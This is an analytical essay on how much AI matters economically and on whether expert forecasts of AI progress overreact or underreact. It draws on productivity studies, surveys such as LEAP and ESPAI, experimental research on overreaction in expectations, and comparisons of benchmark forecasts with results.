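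Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such investments in computer hardware and software would have raised the level of American productivity by 15.9% at the end of 2017. If they are right, someone who thinks computers matter more than official statistics imply may be making a sensible correction.

Anyone can defend a disappointing technology by saying that its benefits are still to come, so this argument is testable only if it comes with a date by which they should appear. Gordon agrees that the inventions of the late nineteenth century took about a hundred years to have their full effect, but he notes that computers began replacing routine clerical work around 1960. By 2012, computers had been in commercial use for longer than electricity had been when factory productivity surged in the 1920s.

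AI may already be past the early dip. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised national figures were showing signs of gains from AI. Brynjolfsson agrees, but The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that the data are noisy, that spending on AI infrastructure could have produced the growth, and that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

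### AI on the Technological Richter Scale

LEAP panelists place AI on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale by dividing 100% among Levels 5 to 10, according to how likely they think AI is to have reached each level by the end of 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The table gives the average probabilities from April and May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The first row is calculated by subtraction.

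| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7: up to "technology of the decade" | A leading brand of windscreen wipers (5), credit cards (7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: "technology of the century" | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9: "technology of the millennium" | Agriculture, the printing press | 24% | 23% |
| 10: "technology of the epoch" | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

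Panelists had answered the same question in the summer of 2025. Among those who answered both times, the mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The share of these experts who thought Level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters moved from Level 7 in 2025 to Level 8 in 2026.

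Although the averages rose, most people's answers changed little. The institute found that 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level.

If working in AI made people overrate it, experts should rank it much higher than superforecasters do, since superforecasters mostly earned their reputations by predicting geopolitical events. But the two groups gave almost the same answers in 2026. The public, which presumably knows AI mainly from the news and everyday use, gave lower answers and changed them least, which is evidence against the idea that publicity alone produces high rankings. However, experts and superforecasters could share a bias if they read the same reports, and the public could be underrating AI.

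### What the scale leaves undefined

Murphy and colleagues call the scale "roughly logarithmic", which means each level multiplies the effect on society by about the same factor. The description doesn't specify that factor. On the earthquake magnitude scale, for example, one step means ten times as much ground movement but about 32 times as much energy. The table shows how much the choice of factor matters.

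| If each level multiplies the effect by | 2 | 10 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rise of 0.20 levels multiplies it by | 1.15 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Superforecasters' rise of 0.39 levels multiplies it by | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Experts' average expected effect, with a Level 8 technology as 1 | 1.4 | 14 | 121 |

The last row weights the size of each level by the probability experts gave it, treating everything below Level 8 as Level 7. If each level is 10 times the size of the one below, experts expect AI on average to have 14 times the effect of electricity, although their mean level is barely above 8. About 80% of that average effect comes from the 11% chance of Level 10. A report that experts "expect AI to be about as important as electricity" is therefore accurate about the mean level but may greatly understate the mean effect.

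The labels also make the ranking harder to interpret, because "technology of the century" describes how rare such an invention is, not how large its effect is. Electricity and the automobile are both at Level 8, even though they spread in much the same decades.

The question also concerns "net impact" on society, so a respondent who expects AI to cure diseases and put millions of people out of work has to decide whether the harm adds to the total or reduces it. It isn't obvious whether respondents should compare AI in 2040 with electricity today or with electricity in 1900, when central power stations were 18 years old, as ChatGPT will be in 2040. In 1900, 97% of American homes had no electric light, so a panel judging electricity by its effects to date might have given it a low level.

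Misjudging the older inventions would change the answers too. If each level represents a factor of 10, a respondent who compares AI with electricity is in effect calculating

level = 8 + log₁₀(AI's effect / electricity's effect)

Someone who thinks electricity had only half its real effect will place AI 0.3 levels too high (log₁₀ 2), which is more than experts' answers rose between 2025 and 2026. Economists' estimates of electricity's effect differ by much more than a factor of two. Growth-accounting estimates put its contribution to American output per worker at 6–8% by 1941, whereas Greenwood and Kopecky's method values it at 92% of consumer spending. The two figures measure different things, but a respondent who switched from one to the other would move AI by about 1.1 levels.

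The same bias can push answers in opposite directions. Silver also gives the internet as an example of Level 8. A respondent who overrates recent inventions might believe the internet had twice its true effect. If they compare AI with the internet, they will rate AI 0.3 levels too low, unless they exaggerate AI by at least as much. If they compare AI with electricity, they will rate AI too high because they underrate the older invention. Chang and Gordon would probably object that the scale itself is mistaken, since it puts the internet on the same level as electricity.

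But a fixed mistake about electricity can't explain why answers rose between the two surveys, because it would raise a person's answer by the same amount in both. Either panelists came to expect more of AI or they changed their view of the older inventions, and over nine months the first is much more likely.

### What AI has been worth so far

The most direct estimate of AI's value to its users comes from a choice experiment like the one on search engines. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. The average payment users required rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying this by the number of users and by twelve months gives a yearly consumer surplus of $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. The Stanford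 Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates it at $183 billion by July 2026.

These totals depend on a minority of enthusiasts. The median user in March 2026 would have accepted about $11.50 a month, less than a tenth of the average. If every user had valued AI at the median, the total would have been $16 billion instead of $172 billion. But 12% of people refused even $500, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped valuations at that amount, so the average may be too low. The offers were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently if they would really lose access.

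American consumers spend roughly $21 trillion a year, so $183 billion is a little under 1% of their spending. Greenwood and Kopecky put the gain from personal computers at 2–3% in 2004, but that was more than a quarter of a century after the Apple II. AI compares less favorably with search engines. In the 2017 choice experiments, the median person wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, more than a hundred times the median for AI when its monthly figure is scaled up to a year. The gap is partly due to the different periods in the questions, since people may demand more than twelve times as much for a year as for a month. Someone who gives up chatbots can also fall back on a search engine.

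AI's surplus grew by 58% in a year, but it can't keep growing in the same way for long. Between March and July 2026, the growth came from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a count in which 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were already using generative AI by March, so even universal adoption would not double the number of users. AI would be worth as much to households as electricity only if each user valued it far more than now.

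### What economists expect AI to add to growth

Forecasts of economic growth are easier to compare with the figures for older technologies than surveys of users are. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical medium-run forecasts of 2.0%. Economists expected growth of 3.5% in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

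Other estimates range widely. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035, but warns that data on AI's early effects are limited. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. Karger and colleagues also cite an OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year for the countries most exposed to AI.

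The table converts these figures into the extra output each would bring in ten years and adds the strongest periods of two older technologies.

| Estimate | Addition to yearly growth (percentage points) | Extra output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Acemoglu | Under 0.07 | Under 0.7% |
| AI, Penn Wharton | About 0.15 | 1.5% |
| AI, OECD | 0.4–1.3 | 4–14% |
| AI, median forecast in Karger and colleagues' survey | 0.5 | 5% |
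| AI, economists' forecast for the rapid scenario | 1.5 | 16% |
| Electricity, United States, 1919–1929 (higher estimate) | 0.37 | 4% |
| Information technology, United States, 1995–2004 | 1.50 | 16% |

The comparison is rough because some rows measure total output and others measure productivity or output per worker. The two rows from Karger and colleagues' survey also subtract the 2.0% baseline, which assumes that AI explains the whole difference. In the rapid scenario, experts expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, so output per worker would grow faster than total output.

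The middle forecasts are close to electricity's best decade, and the rapid scenario matches the peak of information technology. By the standard of growth accounting, then, people who place AI at Level 8 are not obviously exaggerating. But economists' forecasts give little support to Levels 9 and 10, to which LEAP experts assign a combined 35%. Steady growth of 3.5% would be exceptional for a rich country today, but the American economy grew at similar rates after the Second World War. A technology on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans should presumably produce much faster growth. Some economists do consider that possible. Karger and colleagues cite models in which AI automates research as well as production, so that growth keeps accelerating.

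Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they differ on how fast AI will improve. Correcting every expert's impression of the pace of progress would therefore leave most of their disagreement about AI's economic importance unresolved.

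## Do forecasts overreact to recent events?

Experts rated AI's future importance higher in 2026 than in 2025, and many have also changed their dates for human-level AI. Ignoring new evidence would make forecasts worse, so these changes alone are no reason for suspicion. Forecasters overreact when they revise their forecasts further than the evidence justifies.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how far a forecast should move in response to new evidence. Suppose a researcher gives AI a 20% chance of reaching some milestone by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 4. A new result then appears that is three times as likely if AI will reach the milestone by then as if it won't. Tripling the odds gives 3 to 4, or about 43%. A researcher who moves to 60% has overreacted, and one who moves to 25% has underreacted, though both moved in the right direction.

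People seem to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. In the example above, a result 1.1 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false should raise the 20% to about 22%, and people tend to raise it more. A result ten times as likely should raise it to 71%, and people tend to raise it less. A forecaster who follows every product launch could therefore overreact to most AI news and still underreact to the few results that are strong evidence.

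Nobody knows how strong the evidence from a system like ChatGPT was, so we can't calculate how much it should have changed forecasts. We can only look for signs of overreaction that don't require knowing the right answer. Economists have developed several tests for such signs while studying forecasts of inflation and company profits.

### Giving more weight to lived experience

People may overreact because they rely too much on the events of their own lifetimes. Malmendier and Nagel (2012), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, tested this with 57 years of answers from an American survey that asks households how much prices will rise over the next year. In a simplified version of their model, each person keeps a running estimate of inflation and corrects it every quarter:

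new estimate = old estimate + (θ / age in quarters) × (latest inflation − old estimate)

The correction shrinks with age because one more figure adds less to a long history than to a short one. If θ is 1, the estimate is a plain average over the person's life. Malmendier and Nagel estimated θ at 3.044, which favours recent years. For someone now aged T, the share of the total weight on the years since age a is about

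1 − (a/T)^θ

A 30-year-old gives 43% of the weight to the last five years, compared with 17% in a plain average. For a 60-year-old, the figures are 23% and 8%.

Households also use information that everyone shares, such as professional forecasts in the news:

expected inflation = β × forecast from experience + (1 − β) × shared forecast

Malmendier and Nagel estimate that experience has about two thirds of the weight in people's inflation expectations (β = 0.672). Their model explains why, during the high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s, people under 40 at times expected almost three percentage points more inflation than people over 60. The older group also remembered the stable prices of the 1950s and 1960s.

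This preference for recent data wasn't necessarily a mistake. Malmendier and Nagel found that households and professional forecasters both discounted old inflation figures much less than the changes in inflation would have justified, so by that standard they gave recent data too little weight.

If AI researchers learned from their careers in the same way, someone with five years in the field would give the past year about half of the weight, and someone with 20 years would give it 14%. Newcomers should then have reacted much more strongly than veterans to the events before the 2023 ESPAI. But HLMI dates in that survey did not differ significantly with time in the field, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

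### Exaggerating the latest news

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed a different model in 2018, called diagnostic expectations. In this model, people exaggerate whatever the latest news has made more likely:

forecast = sound forecast now + d × (sound forecast now − sound forecast before the news)

A sound forecast gives all the evidence its proper weight, and d is the degree to which a forecaster exaggerates the effect of new evidence. Suppose new evidence justifies moving a date from 2060 to 2050. With d at 0.34, the forecaster moves it by 13.4 years instead of 10, to about 2047. If no further news arrives, the part in brackets is zero at the next forecast, and the date returns to 2050.

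Overreaction differs from learning in that the forecast later moves back. With inflation or profits, economists can also check whether large revisions tend to overshoot the eventual outcome. Forecasts of human-level AI can't be compared with an outcome yet, and new evidence about AI arrives so often that a forecast date rarely has time to move back.

### Overreaction in the laboratory

An experimenter can avoid these difficulties by inventing the series that people forecast. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, generated numbers with a simple rule:

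next value = ρ × latest value + random noise

The persistence, ρ, is the share of the latest value that carries over to the next one. When ρ is 0, each value is independent of the one before, and when it is 1, every change is permanent. The long-run average was zero, so a sound forecast of the next value is ρ times the latest one.

In the main experiment, 207 people saw 40 past values, then made forecasts for another 40 rounds and were paid for accuracy. Afrouzi and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of six levels of persistence, then calculated the level that the person's forecasts implied.

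| True persistence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence implied by the forecasts | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

When each value was independent of the last, people who saw a value 20 above the average predicted that the next would be about 9 above the average, although the best forecast was the average itself. When changes were permanent, people hardly overreacted. They also overreacted more when forecasting further ahead.

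Technical knowledge didn't help. MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science made the same errors, even when Afrouzi and colleagues told them what kind of formula produced the numbers. Two small changes to the screen each reduced the overreaction in next-round forecasts by about two thirds. One added a red line at the long-run average, and the other required people to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before they made a forecast.

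Afrouzi and colleagues conclude that people use the latest value to guess the long-run average because it is already in mind, while using older values takes effort. This explanation is close to availability. They estimated d at 0.34 from the same data, but diagnostic expectations fit the results poorly because they predict no overreaction when values are independent. Economists are still testing other explanations. *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo, 2025) compares diagnostic expectations with the possibilities that people are too confident in their private information or misjudge how long changes last.

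The level of AI capability is very persistent, because methods don't disappear once researchers have found them. The pace of progress may be much less persistent, since a one-off increase in computing power can produce a fast year. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive means forecasting the average pace over decades. People overreacted most in long-range forecasts of things that weren't very persistent, and this may be such a forecast.

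However, participants in the experiment knew only the series' past values, whereas AI researchers know a great deal about what produced a fast year. Professionals also don't always overreact. Afrouzi and colleagues found that stock analysts underreacted when forecasting next-quarter sales for most companies. They cite other studies in which analysts underreacted in short-term earnings forecasts but overreacted in long-term ones.

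### A test that doesn't need the right answer

Even if we can't say what a probability should have been, we can ask whether it moved too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people should change their minds only when they learn something, and that learning should on average make them more certain. They measure the two quantities like this:

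movement = sum of the squared changes in the probability p

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest at a forecast of 50%, where it equals 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. For a sound forecaster, movement on average equals the fall in uncertainty.

For example, before two tosses of a fair coin, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
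|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The four cases are equally likely, and their average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty. No single case matches it.

Now take a forecaster whose probability for some AI milestone goes from 0.2 to 0.5, down to 0.3 and up to 0.6. The movement is

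0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.22

Uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and ends at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the reduction is −0.08. The forecaster has changed their mind three times and become less certain. Excess movement, which is movement minus reduction, is 0.30.

This path doesn't prove that the forecaster overreacted, because the two quantities need to match only on average. Even someone who calculates perfectly will sometimes receive strong evidence in one direction and then strong evidence in the other, as when heads is followed by tails. A single path can be suspicious only if it moves an enormous amount. If a perfect forecaster starts at 0.2, movement must average 0.16 by the time the answer is known. Because movement can't be negative, the chance that it exceeds 3.2, twenty times the average, is at most 5%. Movement on the path above has reached only 0.22.

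The test becomes useful with many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% higher than the reduction in uncertainty, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports betting market showed an excess of less than 5%. The excess can be far larger when ordinary people forecast their own prospects. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) analyzed a nationally representative survey of wage expectations and found about five times as much movement as a sound forecaster would show. Their simulations suggest that measurement error can't explain all of the excess.

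Ordinary tests of accuracy, such as calibration, can also miss excess movement caused by a strong recency effect. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest evidence. This person could be well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, yet their forecasts would swing back and forth without becoming more certain.

### The jump between 2022 and 2023

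The best-known change in AI forecasts came in the 2023 ESPAI. For each round, the table shows when the combined forecast reached a given probability, as reported by Grace and colleagues.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Change from 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| 10% chance of HLMI | | 2029 | 2027 | 2 years earlier |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |
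| 50% chance for 32 specific tasks, on average | | | | 1.0 year earlier |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by 13 years between two surveys 14 months apart, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two surveys. The changes in the dates for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL) were both statistically significant.

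Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, make the jump in the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) look suspicious. In late 2023, the old date for HLMI was about 36 years away and the new one about 24, a cut of one third. If respondents had decided that AI was advancing one and a half times as fast as they had thought, their expected waits for the tasks should also have shrunk by a third, so a task nine years away should have moved three years earlier. The tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

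The comparison can also start from the tasks. If a task was nine years away and its forecast moved one year earlier, the wait shrank by a ninth. Shortening the wait for HLMI by the same proportion would bring it forward by only four years, to 2056. On this reading, respondents' views about particular tasks don't support the other nine years of the 13-year shift, which could be overreaction to a year in which human-level AI was constantly in the news.

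But the mismatch doesn't prove that respondents were inconsistent. They might have concluded that progress would keep speeding up, perhaps because AI would help with research. Suppose someone used to expect a steady pace and now expects it to rise by a rate g each year. A milestone that used to be D years away is now

ln(1 + gD) / g

years away. With g at 3.2%, 36 years become 24, but nine years become only 7.9. The distant milestone moves by 12 years and the task by 1.1, almost exactly as in the survey. A modest change of mind about acceleration could therefore have produced both results.

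The 10% date for HLMI is harder to fit into this explanation. It was about five years away and moved two years earlier, roughly what a uniform speed-up would produce. Expecting the pace to rise by 3.2% a year would have moved it by less than half a year. So the contrast seems to be between kinds of question as much as between near and distant milestones.

Respondents may also have taken chatbots that can write code, translate and pass exams as evidence that one system could eventually do everything, though such chatbots don't bring laundry-folding robots much closer. Forecasts for some tasks couldn't get much shorter because they were already only a year or two. Each respondent saw only four of the tasks, so the people who answered about a given task were mostly not those who answered about HLMI.

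The HLMI date might also have moved because earlier forecasts reacted too slowly. It moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, an average of two years per year, which looks less dramatic than 13 years in 14 months. Respondents in 2022 may have kept an old date when the evidence already favoured an earlier one. In that case, ChatGPT's publicity would have corrected an underreaction, and the 2022 forecast would have been more distorted than the 2023 one.

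### Gaps between questions are larger than the jump

In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to two versions of a question about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Respondents asked for the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away on average. Those asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. The wording alone therefore caused a gap of 17 years, four years more than the 13-year shift in forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

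*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same effect in the raw answers. Respondents asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years, but those asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years gave a median answer of 30%.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is even larger, with FAOL about 70 years later, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Before asking about full automation, the FAOL questions asked about particular occupations, such as surgeon, and asked people to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem more distant.

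The gaps between framings don't explain why forecasts moved between rounds, because both rounds used both framings. Even the framing that produced later dates in 2023, at 34 years, gave a shorter forecast than the combined 37 years in 2022, so the shift was real. The gaps do suggest that respondents work out a date when asked rather than recall a firm one, and their answers could easily depend on what they have read that month.

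The gaps also show how much the headline dates depend on the analysis. Adamczewski combined HLMI and FAOL and took the median of respondents' probabilities instead of the average, which put the 50% date at 2073. He also found that the HLMI result had received far more attention than the FAOL one, so the public mostly heard the earlier date.

The 48-year change in the forecast date for FAOL probably reflects a much smaller change in opinion than it seems to. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original 2023 analysis, the probability of FAOL reaches 50% in 2110 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. When the probability rises that slowly over time, adding a few percentage points can move the 50% date by decades. The date had also moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, and some of that could have been chance.

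### Asking the same people again

To rule out changes in who responded, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) contacted the 2016 ESPAI respondents again in 2019 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. The year by which this group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57.

The change wasn't statistically significant, and the average forecast of such a small group could easily shift by chance. It still counts against a general tendency to bring dates forward after impressive news, because language models improved greatly in those three years and the 49 researchers didn't move their dates sharply earlier. Forecasts from separate samples of researchers also barely changed, from 2058 in 2016 to 2060 in 2019, although the 2019 question used a slightly easier definition of human-level AI.

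Zhang and colleagues' newly contacted respondents did react to the progress in language. In 2019, they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2034, 25 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had, but the forecast for human-level AI hardly changed. In 2023, the forecast for human-level AI became 13 years earlier, while those for specific tasks hardly changed. A simple recency effect would have made both kinds of forecast earlier each time. It seems more likely that researchers in 2019 saw the new language models as progress in one area, and that by 2023 many saw them as a step towards general ability.

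### Forecasters who update often

Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts and can change them at any time, fills in some of the gaps between surveys. Its median date for a "weakly general" AI fell by roughly a decade in the spring of 2022, after Google and others published a series of strong results. This was months before ChatGPT, so the forecasters evidently didn't need a famous product to change their minds. The 2022 ESPAI, conducted that summer, found almost the same HLMI date as in 2016. Either the volunteers overreacted to the spring's results or the researchers surveyed were slow to react.

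Changes in the Metaculus median are hard to interpret because the group of forecasters changes. Commenters on the forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* suggest several reasons why two Metaculus questions gave seemingly inconsistent dates, including that different people may answer each question and that forecasters can forget to update. If enthusiastic newcomers join after a widely reported breakthrough, the median will move even though nobody has changed their mind. Forecasts that nobody has revisited will make it move less.

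The gap between two median dates can also differ from the median expected gap, as one commenter points out. Suppose one person expects weak general AI in 2028 and strong general AI in 2030, a second expects them in 2030 and 2050, and a third in 2040 and 2041. The median dates are 2030 and 2041, which are 11 years apart, but the median expected gap is two years.

Forecasters who explain their revisions provide better evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, have published regular updates since. During 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median date for artificial general intelligence from about 2028 to about 2030. In mid-2026, their group reported slightly earlier dates than in its previous update. Either overreaction or mixed evidence could explain this kind of reversal.

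The forecasters' reasoning in the 2026 update suggests that they were trying not to overreact. They wanted to know how quickly AI was increasing programmers' speed. Anthropic staff had reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 times the normal speed in seven months, so the gain above normal had doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was above its long-term trend, and Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues' judgment. Lengthening the doubling time has much the same effect as the red line in the laboratory, which drew attention away from the latest value and towards the average.

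They also acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen figures that confirmed their existing views. According to Augenblick and Rabin's analysis, strong confirmation bias leads to too little movement in beliefs. A forecaster who publishes a date and then defends it publicly could easily change it too slowly.

### What a formal test would need

Nobody seems to have published a test of excess movement in AI timelines. ESPAI can't support one because it has had few rounds and its samples change. Dates are also much harder to test than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of changing estimates, however erratic, could come from a sound forecaster if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. For estimates of dates, the test compares the squared changes with the fall in variance, so it requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was.

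That uncertainty is very large for human-level AI. Suppose the possible dates have a standard deviation of 40 years, and so a variance of 1,600. A sound forecaster's squared revisions should then add up to 1,600, on average, by the time the answer is known. One revision of 13 years contributes 169, or about a tenth of the total. The comparison is rough because the test uses the mean date and ESPAI reports the median, but a 13-year revision isn't by itself a sign of overreaction.

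LEAP would be a much better source because it has a fixed panel and checkable questions. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test on data with a total movement below 3. A question that starts at 30% has an uncertainty of 0.21, so a sound forecaster would reach a total of 3 after about 15 such questions. More questions would be better, and they should cover different subjects, because hundreds of panelists reacting to the same news about one question provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent forecasters would.

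## Have experts expected too much or too little?

We can judge whether forecasts were right only from questions with known answers, not from tests of how forecasts change. If excitement about recent advances had inflated experts' forecasts, AI should by now have fallen short of them. Forecasts made after November 2022, when ChatGPT brought AI into the news, are the most useful to check because earlier forecasters had less to be excited about.

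### A tournament from before ChatGPT

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results that AI systems reached by mid-2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
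|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Good forecasters are sometimes surprised, but four surprises in the same direction suggest a shared error. If the results had been independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 0.2% chance of all four. The results were closely related, since better language models raised all the scores at once. Even so, the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which experts put at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%.

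Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress on two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million. A general reluctance to predict change can't explain errors in both directions.

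Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend, though this is partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. If salience inflates forecasts, it should have inflated these, because most of the group followed AI closely and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI reports the group's median forecasts for five benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the actual gain on each benchmark divided by the gain the group expected.

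| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

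The starting scores include those of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced in December 2024. Some people seem to have answered with older scores in mind.

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the one for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen people gave and found that many had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench. They had misjudged the companies' incentives, an error that has little to do with memory.

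The group also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. But it overestimated how worried the public would be. Its median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Salience could easily produce this error, since people who think about AI every day may assume that others do too.

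LEAP's panelists made a similar forecast in spring 2026, when they estimated the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

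The experts' forecast implies a surprisingly slow pace. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining 255 days takes

log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 1.18 doublings

or one doubling every 216 days. METR's long-run figure was 196 days, and its figure for models released since 2023 was 131. Those rates describe tasks completed with 50% success, but if the 80% horizon grows equally fast, the newer rate gives 5.8 hours by the end of the year. Experts may have allowed for METR running out of hard tasks. Otherwise, they gave the recent speed-up too little weight.

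In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, scored 18 months of forecasts by himself and others. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In October, he thought his own forecast of 6 hours by year end was on track.

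Some of Todd's own forecasts were far too low. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher figure than most of the panel gave. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The outcomes fell within his stated ranges for three of his five formal forecasts, and progress was much faster than he expected for the other two. He chose which forecasts to discuss, so they aren't a random sample, but he had little reason to exaggerate his own mistakes.

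### ESPAI's dated tasks

ESPAI has the longest record of dated predictions. Since 2016, it has asked researchers when AI will be able to do tasks such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Scott Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the median answers for 32 tasks with what AI had done by then.

The 2016 respondents did well. By Alexander's count, they expected six tasks too early and six too late. It is fairer to count only the tasks whose expected dates had arrived, whether or not AI had done them. Alexander's table has 11 tasks that respondents expected AI to do by 2023, and AI had done five. That is almost exactly the half that good forecasts should get right, since each date had a 50% chance attached.

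The 2022 respondents appear to have done much worse, but the evidence for this is weak. AI had already done nine of the tasks, all before the expected date. But none of the expected dates was earlier than 2024, so any task done by 2023 was bound to be early.

Alexander's other finding is stronger. Respondents had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. If their judgments were sound, only about three of the 32 tasks should ever happen that early. The surprises weren't independent, though, because ChatGPT accounted for five of the nine tasks.

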